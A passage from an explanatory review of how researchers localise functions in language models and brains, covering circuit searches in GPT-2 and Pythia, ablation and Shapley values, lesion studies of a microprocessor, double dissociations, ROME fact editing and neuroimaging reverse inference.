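Searching within the 11 edges, they found three that scored 86.7%. These run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to attention head 10.7, and from that head to the output. This is surprising because Wang and colleagues had classified 10.7 as a negative name mover, a head that lowers the scores of the names it attends to.

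A possible explanation is that the head attends equally to every position, because the three-edge subgraph gives it the content it should copy but no information about where to attend. An IOI sentence contains the wrong name twice and the right name once, so the head would lower the wrong name's score about twice as much. The right name would then win without the heads that normally find and copy it. If so, the subgraph gets the right answer by a different method from the one Wang and colleagues described in the full model.

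Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is necessary on its own. When they removed one from the full model, accuracy stayed at 99.8% or above, but when they removed any two, it fell to about 31%. Removing one edge already breaks a chain of three, so removing the second must have affected other routes through the same components.

When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three edges in their search, they found no subgraph that scored above 80% on IOI. They then split the task by the order of the names. In the ABBA pattern, Mary and John go to the store and John gives something to Mary. The BABA pattern reverses the first two names. For each pattern alone, they found sparse subgraphs that worked well without the three edges.

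But splitting the task also makes it easier. The right answer is always the first name in ABBA sentences and the second name in BABA sentences, so a subgraph could succeed on either pattern by position alone, without detecting the repeated name. The split therefore changes the behaviour the subgraph has to explain. For the mixed task, the search found no good substitute for the three edges.

### The subset-sum argument

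Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. They assume each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's scores, so a subgraph's effect is the sum of its edges' amounts. There are far more possible subgraphs than noticeably different sums, so some subgraphs must have nearly the same effect.

To make this precise, suppose that a network has E edges and each subgraph uses s of them. Let B be the most that any edge can add to or subtract from a score, and let D be the number of scores that have to match, counted over all the prompts. Divide the range of possible sums into bins of width δ. The argument then compares two numbers:

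Number of subgraphs = E! / (s! (E − s)!)

Number of bins ≤ (2sB/δ + 1)^D, with 2sB/δ rounded up

If there are more subgraphs than bins, at least two subgraphs must share a bin, and their scores differ by no more than δ. For example, a graph with eight edges has 70 subgraphs with four edges. If B is 1, δ is 0.5 and only one score has to match, there are 17 bins, so at least one bin contains five or more subgraphs. If two scores have to match, there are 17² = 289 bins, more than the 70 subgraphs, so no two subgraphs have to share a bin.

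To show that two subgraphs can also have little overlap, the proof needs a bin with too many subgraphs for them all to be close variants of one another. It then assumes that the model's preferred token leads by enough that small differences in the scores do not change the answer.

The argument has three weaknesses as an account of GPT-2:

- **The effects of edges may not add up.** McGrath and colleagues found that removing one layer changes what others contribute. Setting about 97% of the edges to zero is also a very large change, for which a simple sum is unlikely to be accurate.
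- **The numbers may be too small.** The proof counts one edge for each head and each MLP block, which gives 156 in GPT-2 small. Even if each bin is as wide as the largest contribution of a single edge, this is enough to guarantee a match on only about 20 scores.
- **The two subgraphs may both be wrong.** Sharing a bin means that they agree with each other. The proof assumes, and does not derive, that they also stay close to the full model.

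The proof therefore shows how several circuits could arise, but the evidence that GPT-2 has them has to come from the searches.

### Different circuits with the same function

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. They used five language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the target. The words came from one of four bands, based on how common they were in the models' training text, or from a mixture of all four.

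They extracted three circuits for each model and condition, 75 in total. Their method, ACDC, tests edges one at a time and removes those whose removal hardly changes the model's next-token probabilities. Each removed edge carries the value it has on a corrupted prompt instead of zero.

The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The difference is small but statistically reliable. Someone who compared only the edges might conclude that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

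The functional tests did not support that conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions and added those specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the same band. They also copied the model's internal state at the last position from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the copied state at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This test used the whole model, so it did not depend on how they had found the circuits.

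They also found a shared core. The strict core, made up of the edges found in all five conditions, recovered from 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. It still included most of the induction heads in the larger models, and all of them in one model. In the four larger models, the majority core, made up of the edges found in at least three conditions, recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strict core was missing. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, the majority core again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

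A negative result like this is convincing only if the method can detect a real difference. As a positive control, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the model should copy a word from the prompt, and another meant it should ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks. The overlap between circuits was 0.79 for the same rule and 0.21 for different rules, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

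### Why one core vanishes and the other does not

Chen and colleagues' core shrank to 11 edges, while Bayat Makou and colleagues' majority core did nearly everything. The two studies differ in almost every choice of method:

| | Chen and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model and task | GPT-2 small, mainly IOI | Five Pythia models, mainly copying |
| Search | Learned scores, with a penalty for reuse | One edge at a time, with no penalty |
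| Edges outside the circuit | Set to zero | Take values from a corrupted prompt |
| What the search preserves | The choice between two answers | The probabilities of all tokens |
| A correct answer | The right answer beats one alternative | The right token beats every other token |
| An edge is in the core if it occurs in | All 20 subgraphs | At least three of five conditions |

The last row alone could account for much of the disagreement. Suppose each circuit has an 80% chance of including a certain edge. The edge then has a 94% chance of being in at least three of five circuits, a 33% chance of being in all five and only a 1% chance of being in all 20. Fairly consistent circuits can therefore have no edges common to all of them. Counting the edges that occur in most of Chen and colleagues' 20 subgraphs would show whether this happened in GPT-2.

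The core's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers test it. An edge-level test keeps only the selected edges, while a source-level test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. In the Pythia models, the strictly shared core had an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level and 0.51 to 0.99 at source level. The gap between the two levels grew from 0.22 in the smallest model to 0.85 in the largest.

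Bayat Makou and colleagues regard the higher scores as inflated, because edges that the search had rejected contribute to them. That objection is fair if the claim is about edges. But a localisation such as "these heads copy the name" is about components and does not specify every connection, so the source-level test matches it more closely. By that test, the components in the core are nearly sufficient in some of the models, although the selected edges are not.

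Edges may also be the wrong units for counting mechanisms. In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) trained small "student" networks to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. They then counted the directions in the student's weight space needed to recover its performance. Each direction is a combination of changes to many weights. While the student was narrower than the teacher, each extra neuron added about 10.8 directions. Beyond that width, each extra neuron added only 1.7 directions, although it brought 21 new weights. Methods that removed individual weights or neurons still had to keep more of them as the student grew wider, so the spare capacity was spread over combinations of weights. If the same is true of language models, two circuits with different edges could be partial descriptions of one mechanism spread over many edges.

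### Does the search create the alternatives?

A search that adjusts about 32,500 scores until a subgraph does the task is a form of training. It does not change the weights, but it could assemble a subgraph that solves the task in a way the model never does. Setting the other edges to zero makes this more likely, because the remaining parts operate in conditions that do not occur in the intact network. The head in the three-edge subgraph, which has no information about where to attend, may be an example.

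Chen and colleagues reply that other search methods also give varying results. ACDC has no learned scores, but it found different circuits for IOI when they changed only the order in which it examined the heads in each layer. When they ablated edges using values from corrupted prompts, 174 of 608 edges (29%) were in every circuit, compared with 302 of 6,951 (4%) when they used zeros. Circuits can therefore vary without learned scores, but zero ablation seems to increase the variation considerably.

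In the most informative comparison, Chen and colleagues used a method called Edge Pruning and changed only the goal of the search. When the subgraph had to match the model's probabilities for all tokens, the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.34. When the subgraph only had to favour the right name, the lowest overlap was 0.064.

They interpret the higher figure as a false sign of stability, because they think matching every probability forces the search to keep edges unrelated to the task. But the lower figure may also be misleading, because very different subgraphs can meet the loose requirement of choosing between two names. Similarly, far fewer circuits passed in the lobster simulations when the bursts needed realistic timing as well as the right order. How many circuits a behaviour has depends on how much of the output counts as part of it. Even under the stricter requirement,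 the overlap was only 0.34, far below what a unique circuit would produce.

A useful control would be to run the same search on a network with random weights. If the search also found small, accurate subgraphs there, finding them in GPT-2 would be little evidence of what training had produced.

### How to show that the intact network uses a circuit

Chen and colleagues distinguish their subgraphs from backup heads on the grounds that the subgraphs are already active in normal operation. But nearly every edge in a transformer carries some signal on every input, so activity is weak evidence for this distinction, which should rest on whether the output depends on the signal.

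Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why searches may return different circuits. The search may be unstable, several subgraphs may meet the same criteria, or the model may really have several independent pathways. Their results support the first two and are compatible with the third, but they say that establishing the third would require targeted ablation of several circuits.

Such an experiment would start with the intact network and remove circuit A, circuit B and then both. The possible relations between A and B predict different results:

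| Relation between A and B | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is sufficient, and both are in use | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| B is a backup for A | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| The network uses only A | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| A and B share an essential part | Fails | Fails | Fails |

GPT-2 small failed at IOI without subgraph A and also without subgraph B, possibly because the two share an essential part. A better test would keep the 96 shared edges and remove only the edges unique to each subgraph. If the model could still do the task after either removal alone but not after both together, researchers would still need to determine whether A and B were both working circuits or one was a backup for the other. They could do this by measuring B's contribution before and after removing A, as McGrath and colleagues did for layers.

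Activation patching could provide more direct evidence. A researcher could run the model on a sentence whose answer is "Mary" and replace only the signals in A with those from a sentence whose answer is "Anna". If the model uses A to choose the name, its preference should shift towards "Anna".

A circuit that the model uses should also reproduce the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small makes more mistakes when an extra sentence repeats the correct name, so that both names occur twice. If the three-edge subgraph works by lowering the scores of repeated names, it should do little better than guessing on these sentences. That result would show that the full model relies on something more.

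A network's activity and output do not determine how it is connected. In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) built two recurrent networks, whose neurons feed back into one another, with different connections but identical activity and output. Adding noise to the input did not reveal the difference. When they trained both networks on the same task, only one stopped improving for a while. Two explanations that fit a network's present behaviour equally well can therefore make different predictions about how it will learn.

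## What activation, lesions and ablation can show about a component

Most localisation claims about brains or language models rest on one of three inferences, each from an observation about a component to a conclusion about whether it performs some function F.

| Observation | Conclusion | How the conclusion can be false |
|---|---|---|
| The component is active during F | It performs F | One-to-many: it is active because of another function that the same task involves |
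| F fails without the component | It performs F | One-to-many: it supplies something that F and many other functions need |
| F survives without the component | It does not perform F | Many-to-one: another component can perform F too |

Inferences from activation, lesions and ablation would all be safe if components and behaviours mapped one to one, each component were active only while performing its function, and removing one component did not disturb the others. Otherwise the observations are still evidence, but their strength depends on the system.

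### From activity to function

Neuroscientists make a reverse inference when they conclude from activity in a brain region that a person is using a particular mental process. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, gives an example from research on rats. The striatum, a region that researchers associate with reward, was more active when the rats suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and the experimenters concluded that suckling was more rewarding. This does not follow, because the striatum might be active for other reasons. It may still be evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. If L means that a task involves language and A means that a region is active, then:

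P(L|A) = P(A|L) P(L) / [P(A|L) P(L) + P(A|not L) P(not L)]

P(L) is the prior, the probability of L before anyone looks at the scan. To estimate the other terms, Poldrack searched BrainMap, a database of imaging results, for activity within a 20 mm cube in Broca's area:

| | Language | Not language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 | 365 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 | 2,857 |
| Total | 869 | 2,353 | 3,222 |

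The total matches the number of experimental comparisons in the database at the time. The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8.5%). With a prior of 0.5, the probability that a task involves language, given activity in the area, is:

0.191 × 0.5 / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

Activity therefore multiplies the odds of language by about 2.3. This multiplier is called the Bayes factor, and by a common convention, anything below 3 is weak evidence. The conclusion also depends heavily on the prior probability. If language seemed only 10% likely beforehand, activity raises the probability to 20%. Inactivity is even weaker evidence, since it lowers a prior probability of 50% only to 47%.

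A smaller region gives stronger evidence. When Poldrack repeated the search with a 4 mm cube, the Bayes factor was 4.5, and with a 40 mm cube it was 1.7. Broca's area, as researchers often define it, has about the volume of a 28 mm cube. The estimates also depend on how the database classifies experiments. The category "language" covers speech, syntax, meaning and more, so a region could be a poor sign of language in general but a good sign of one of these.

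### When almost the whole brain responds

The calculation treats a region as either active or not, but whether a region counts as active depends partly on how much data the experimenter collects. Researchers at the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) showed this in 2012 by having people tell letters from numbers over 500 trials, far more than usual. According to Westlin and colleagues, about 20% of the brain's voxels (the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain) responded significantly after 25 trials, most of them in the primary visual cortex. After 500 trials, about 72% did, and the figure rose to about 96% when the researchers stopped assuming that the response has the same shape everywhere. NIMH's *BOLD Connectivity Dynamics* attributes the isolated spots on ordinary brain maps to noise and overly strict models of the response rather than to localised function.

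The finding that 72% of the brain responded undermines the argument that regions that look inactive must be uninvolved, but it does not show that all of this tissue helps to tell letters from numbers. A voxel counted as responding if its signal changed in time with the task. That could happen because the voxel receives the result of a computation done elsewhere, or because people become more alert whenever the task starts. The researchers did not disrupt any region, so they could not distinguish these possibilities from a real contribution.

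*Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks* (2023) found significant changes in nearly all regions during every task, including regions with no expected role, but the strongest were in the traditional places, such as the occipital lobe for visual tasks. The size of a response may therefore still help to localise a function when its presence does not. If a region is active in 95% of language tasks and 95% of all other tasks, the Bayes factor is 1, so activity in that region is no evidence of whether a task involves language.

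### Removing one of two components

Removing a component tests whether it makes a difference, which recording its activity cannot do. But the result also depends on what the other components can do. Suppose a system has two components, A and B. In an OR system, either is enough for the behaviour. In an AND system, the behaviour needs both. Let 1 stand for success and 0 for failure:

| Components present | OR system | AND system |
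|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Removing only A or only B from the intact OR system changes nothing, which could suggest that neither component matters. Removing either one from the AND system destroys the behaviour, so each appears to be responsible for all of it. Testing each component alone gives the opposite impression, that A does everything in the OR system and nothing in the AND system.

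The Shapley value, from game theory, combines these tests. Imagine adding the components one at a time in a random order. A component's Shapley value is the average improvement when it joins. With v for performance, the value for A is:

φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

In the OR system this is ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½. In the AND system it is ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1 − 0) = ½. The value for B is also ½ in both systems.

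| | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR system | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| AND system | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

Removing one component at a time gives no credit to the components of the OR system, and gives the components of the AND system credit that adds up to twice the performance. Shapley values correct both errors, but they are the same for the two systems. To tell the systems apart, we can calculate the interaction, v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither), which is −1 for OR and +1 for AND.

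Neither removing components nor calculating their Shapley values can show whether two components both work all the time or one is a backup for the other, as in the Hydra effect.

Suppose a behaviour needs A together with either B or C. Removing one component at a time gives A an effect of 1 and B and C effects of 0. The Shapley values are 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C, which shows that B and C can contribute. But A would also get 2/3 if it only provided shared support, like a power supply, so its value can't distinguish that role from a more specific one.

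The calculation also requires every combination of components. Twelve components have 4,096 combinations, but the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small have about 10⁴³, so researchers can only sample the combinations.

Brain lesions are harder to interpret than these examples. Westlin and colleagues point out that a lesion may also cut fibres that only pass through the region. A lesion also shows what the rest of the brain can do without the region, which may differ from what the region contributes when the brain is intact.

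### Breaking a microprocessor one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand. They simulated all 3,510 switching transistors in the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the processor's behaviours. They then disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

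| Effect of disabling a transistor | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No game failed | 1,565 | 45% |
| One game failed | 186 | 5% |
| Two games failed | 200 | 6% |
| All three games failed | 1,560 | 44% |

(These counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

The processor's transistors implement simple operations, such as parts of an adder, that are not specific to any game. Jonas and Kording therefore call it grossly misleading to conclude from the lesions that some are Donkey Kong transistors. Some lesions stop only one game, probably because it needs an operation during start-up that the other two do not. It is a mistake to name a component's function after the behaviour that fails without it. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if they could have controlled exactly which code the processor was running.

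*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* tested which transistors a video game needed by disabling them one at a time. It disabled each transistor by forcing it to stay on, which can send a false signal to the rest of the chip. Some games may therefore have stopped because of the false signal, and not because they needed the transistor.

The transistors' activity was misleading too. Some switched at a rate that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, just as some neurons respond to brightness. But Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they examined were not directly related to pixel brightness.

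Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from processors in many ways, so the failure of these methods on a processor does not prove that they fail on brains. They also accept that disabling a larger part, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly identify its function. Single transistors may be too small to have functions that a video game player would recognise.

### Double dissociations

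When a patient can do one task but not another, the failed task may simply be harder. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) compares this to a knee injury that prevents running but not walking. Both depend on the knee, but running puts more demand on it. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one patient does better on task 1 and another does better on task 2. They have often taken this pattern as evidence that each task has its own module.

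Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes two patients with reading problems who form such a pair:

| | Abstract words read correctly | Concrete words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Patient CAV | 55% | 36% |
| Patient PW | 13% | 67% |

A single system can sometimes explain a double dissociation. Suppose performance on task 1 falls steadily as damage increases, while performance on task 2 is unaffected until half the system is gone and then collapses. A patient with mild damage will do better on task 2, and a patient with severe damage will do better on task 1. But the first patient will do better than the second on both tasks. CAV and PW each did better than the other on one kind of word, so a difference in the amount of damage is not enough to explain their results.

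Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced a similar pattern in an artificial network that had no separate module for either kind of word. The network learned to map the letters of 40 words to their meanings, and then to their sounds. "Clean-up" units helped it settle on the right meaning. Each meaning was a pattern of features, and concrete words had more features than abstract ones. Removing connections from the letters to the next layer mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words benefited more from feedback between units because they had more features, and so depended less on the direct route from the letters.

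Bullinaria accepts the result but disputes what it shows. Bullinaria argues that the two places Plaut damaged carried out different processing steps, and that concrete and abstract words depended on those steps to different degrees. Whether to call the two places modules is, for Bullinaria, a question of terminology. On this reading, the double dissociation did reveal a division of labour, but between the processing steps rather than the two kinds of word.

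Malharin and colleagues tested whether damage in one place could impair abstract words more in some cases and concrete words more in others. Their simpler network had only two sets of connections, one from letters to meanings and one among the units for meaning. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each and removed 10 to 80% of the connections at random. Damage to the letter connections usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level of damage some of the 100 networks did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units disproportionately impaired only concrete words.

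This is a double dissociation by the standard they adopt, which requires only one case in each direction. That standard is easy to meet with 100 randomly damaged networks, because some will probably fall on each side by chance. Bullinaria also warns that a single unit in a small network can matter so much that it acts as a module. In Bullinaria's simulations, apparent double dissociations disappeared as the networks got larger. The safest conclusion from a double dissociation is that the two tasks do not depend on all parts of the system in the same way. Nick Chater, who has worked with Bullinaria on the question, argues that each case has to be judged individually, alongside other evidence.

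### Editing a fact where tracing does not find it

In 2022, researchers introduced ROME, a method that rewrites a fact in a language model by changing the weights of one MLP block. They relied on the idea that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it, and chose the block by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, a model given "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns. If the probability rises to 0.462, restoring those layers has recovered half of the loss.

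Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best at the layers where tracing locates a fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, states correctly. For many of these facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range usually edited with ROME and a related method. They applied ROME at various layers to replace each fact with a false one, and scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

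At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to change (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers the correlation was close to zero. They then asked how much of the variation in success each factor could explain:

| Information used to predict success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
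| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer was known, tracing added only 0.1 percentage points, perhaps partly because ROME almost always worked. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. ROME's consistent success is also the main problem for the original idea, since an edit can succeed nearly anywhere, including places where tracing finds little of the fact.

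Every layer in a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so a change at one layer can override information from another. The best layer to edit therefore need not be the one that normally supplies the information. Hase and colleagues also tried versions of the editing task that were closer to tracing. In the closest version, the edit had to restore the right answer despite noise added to the subject tokens. Tracing results were then somewhat related to edit success, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

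Their result shows that a successful edit is only weak evidence for a localisation. Many studies had edited the place they identified and reported that the behaviour changed, without checking whether an edit elsewhere would have worked equally well. Causal tracing may still be right about where the information is.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Later researchers also asked what we can learn about a group of individual neurons when changing them changes a model's answer. In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported that Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but answered "Simba" without a particular group of 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied similar groups in four smaller models. Each group had 12 neurons, few enough to test all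 4,096 subsets.

Yavuz had Qwen3-0.6B choose the capital of a country from two options. Yavuz selected 12 neurons that mattered when set to zero, and measured the margin, which is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. Setting all 12 to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The neurons' effects were additive, and the same group had a similar effect on ten new questions.

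All of this suggests that the neurons help the model identify capitals, but they do not appear to carry information about which capital is right. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by about 0.12 around 2.53. The model therefore seems to need the neurons at roughly their usual level, regardless of which capital is right. Comparing them with random neurons could not reveal this.

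The other study used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba first, then Scar. This time Yavuz kept the 12 neurons but gave them the activations they had when the model answered only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). An answer "flipped" if this made the model prefer the first-step answer, such as "Simba".

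| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons needed to flip an answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Questions with two non-overlapping subsets that each flip the answer | 3 | 7 | 7 |

When the models wrote out their answers, most of the flipped ones began with the first-step answer. Most questions needed far fewer neurons than the full group. For *The Lion King*, four neurons were enough in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama.

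In the last row, changing either subset is enough to replace the right answer with the wrong one, so the subsets are alternative ways of producing the wrong answer. For producing the right answer, they behave more like the parts of an AND system than like the two separate mechanisms of an OR system.

Finding two non-overlapping subsets also doesn't show that there are two mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 4, any five neurons will flip the answer, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the margin is 8, it takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must overlap. The real results fit this pattern. Among the questions the full group flipped, 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4 had non-overlapping subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact numbers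 deserve less weight than the direction. The test for the subsets also used only scores, and Yavuz did not check whether the non-overlapping ones changed the text the model wrote.

These 12 neurons were more specific than those in the study of capitals. Their effects were similar when Yavuz rephrased the question, but much weaker on other questions. Even so, giving the neurons activations from an unrelated two-step question reduced the typical margin by 85 to 92%. Much of the effect therefore comes from disturbing the right answer, which does not require information about Simba.

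Yavuz chose the neurons mainly by their measured or estimated individual effects, and may have excluded important ones as a result. If two neurons can each do the same job, like the components of the OR system, changing either one alone would have no effect, so the search could have missed both.

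## Choosing finer parts, larger networks or broader functions

When a component seems to have several functions, researchers may have picked out the wrong components or described the functions badly. A new list of components or functions helps only if it makes the mapping simpler without losing mutual information, as the two mergers did in the 16-occasion example. Researchers have tried broader functions and both larger and finer components.

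### One abstract operation for each region

Cathy Price and Karl Friston argued for broader functions in 2005. Their test case was the left posterior lateral fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. Other researchers had found it more active when people looked at words than at checkerboards, and had concluded that it identifies the visual form of words. Price and Friston pointed out that it also responds when people name pictures or patches of colour, make decisions about actions, or read Braille. According to *Beyond the Visual Word Form Area*, researchers still disagree about whether the area responds more strongly to written words than to other things people can name, such as tools and faces.

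Price and Friston wanted a description abstract enough to cover every task that activates the region, and suggested "sensorimotor integration", the combining of perceptual and motor information. If every region had a label like this, researchers could infer the function from the activity and vice versa. Price and Friston would drop labels such as "identifying word forms", because they thought word processing arises from interactions between stages and has no area of its own.

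Klein (2012), in *Cognitive Ontology and Region- versus Network-oriented Analyses*, uses a computer routine, the fast Fourier transform, to explain the appeal of this idea. The routine converts a signal that varies over time into a mixture of frequencies. It does this in every program that uses it, and the description is precise enough that anyone who knows the input can work out the output.

The label "sensorimotor integration" lacks that precision. Klein objects that nearly all of the cortex integrates perceptual and motor information, so the label cannot explain why reading activates this region and not another. If this is the region's function, it is also hard to think of a theory of reading that activity there would contradict.

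In the 16-occasion example, counting f1, f2 and f3 as one function lowers the one-to-many measure from 0.25 bits to zero, but it raises the many-to-one measure from 0.75 to 1.561 bits and reduces the mutual information to zero. Each component then has only one function, but all the components share it. Price and Friston hoped to predict function from activity and activity from function, but someone who knows only that a task needs sensorimotor integration cannot tell which region will respond. Inferring the function from the activity is safe but adds little. If 98 of every 100 tasks need sensorimotor integration, seeing the region respond can raise the probability that a task needs it from 98% to at most 100%.

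A better abstract description may not exist. Klein gives the example of a piston in a diesel truck. Usually it compresses fuel and air and passes the resulting power to the crankshaft. When the driver uses the engine brake, the piston takes power from the wheels to compress air, which slows the truck. Klein thinks a description covering both would be something like "speeds the truck up, slows it down or keeps it steady", which is true of everything in the engine. But "compresses the gas in a cylinder" also covers both cases and is true of very little else in the engine. That description works because it describes what the piston does, whereas Klein's describes what happens to the truck. A brain region might have an equally specific operation, but looking for what its tasks have in common may not reveal it.

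More recent labels vary in the same respect. Genon and colleagues report that the anterior insula is active in so many tasks that its role may be to keep people engaged in whatever they are doing. That role would be shared support and would explain little about any particular task. The left rostral dorsal premotor cortex responds when people recall something, imagine a scene or deceive someone, all of which involve abstracting from the present situation. Genon and colleagues speculate that the region processes sequences in order to make predictions. This idea is easier to test, because the region should then also respond to sequence tasks that require no imagination.

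Genon and colleagues also warn that a scanner cannot separate neighbouring groups of neurons, so a broad label may only summarise several specialised groups. The insula may be an example. *Convergent and selective representations of pain, appetitive processes, aversive processes* divides it into zones that serve many domains and zones that are selective for one. Assigning a single function to the whole insula would hide that difference.

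Researchers can predict brain activity from the features of a task, and those features from brain activity, without assigning each region a single function. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* does this with data from 837 people in 30 studies, describing the tasks by many specific features from one shared vocabulary.

### Networks in place of regions

Klein recommends working out what networks of regions do before returning to the individual regions. But experimenters usually infer the network from the task, assuming that similar tasks use the same network, and they may disagree about which tasks are similar. For example, part of the fusiform gyrus responds more to faces than to houses. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues took this as support for a module specialised for faces. Alumit Ishai and colleagues made the same comparison but thought that people recognise faces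 and houses by the same distributed process, which the two kinds of image engage differently. The two groups disagreed about whether people were doing two tasks or one, so the scans could not show which interpretation was right.

One can test such assumptions by checking whether supposedly different tasks produce different patterns of activity. Klein describes a 2010 meta-analysis in which Lenartowicz and colleagues did this for four proposed parts of cognitive control: selecting a response, holding one back, switching between tasks, and working memory. The classifier they trained distinguished most of the patterns fairly well, but it distinguished task switching much less well, so task switching may not be a separate function. The patterns it could distinguish still overlapped, so none of the four functions had a region to itself, and telling functions apart in this case required looking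 at networks rather than single regions.

Networks can have several functions too. In 2014 Luiz Pessoa argued that moving from regions to networks eases the problem, but that we should not expect it to produce a one-to-one mapping. *Spatial confluence of psychological and anatomical network constructs in the human brain* found that the networks researchers call "self" and "social" belong to the same cluster. The networks they call "executive control", "cognitive control" and "attention" also cluster together.

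This could mean that one network has several functions, or that psychologists have several names for one function. Klein takes the second view of moral reasoning. Moral decisions activate much the same regions as imagining oneself in someone else's position, so Klein regards moral reasoning as an instance of that more general ability. However, the overlap is also consistent with one network having two separate functions.

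The boundaries of a network are also unclear. *Evaluating the reliability, validity, and utility of overlapping networks* reports that regions in the networks for cognitive control also belong to a wide range of other networks. Westlin and colleagues criticise the usual methods for imposing sharp boundaries on networks that overlap.

A function can still have several structures when the units are larger. Westlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched videos meant to make them feel anger, disgust or loss. An algorithm that searched for recurring patterns of activity across the brain found several reliable ones within each emotion. Some of this variety may have come from the videos, which would have differed in much more than the emotion they caused. "Anger" may also cover several distinct states. Each emotion may still have a single pattern of its own, but this experiment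 did not find one.

Using networks as the parts can also make a one-to-one mapping too easy to find. Ten regions can form 1,023 different networks, so a researcher could give every task its own network. That would only restate which regions were active in which task. The mapping becomes an explanation if a network identified from some tasks predicts what will happen in others.

### When grouping improves a causal description

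In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a way of comparing coarse and fine descriptions of the same system. They imagine someone setting the system to each of its N possible states equally often and recording which state comes next. Effective information is the mutual information between the state that was set and the state that follows. *Emergence as the conversion of information* breaks it into two terms:

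Effective information = determinism − degeneracy

Determinism = log₂ N − average uncertainty about the next state, given the current one

Degeneracy = log₂ N − entropy of the next state, over all the trials

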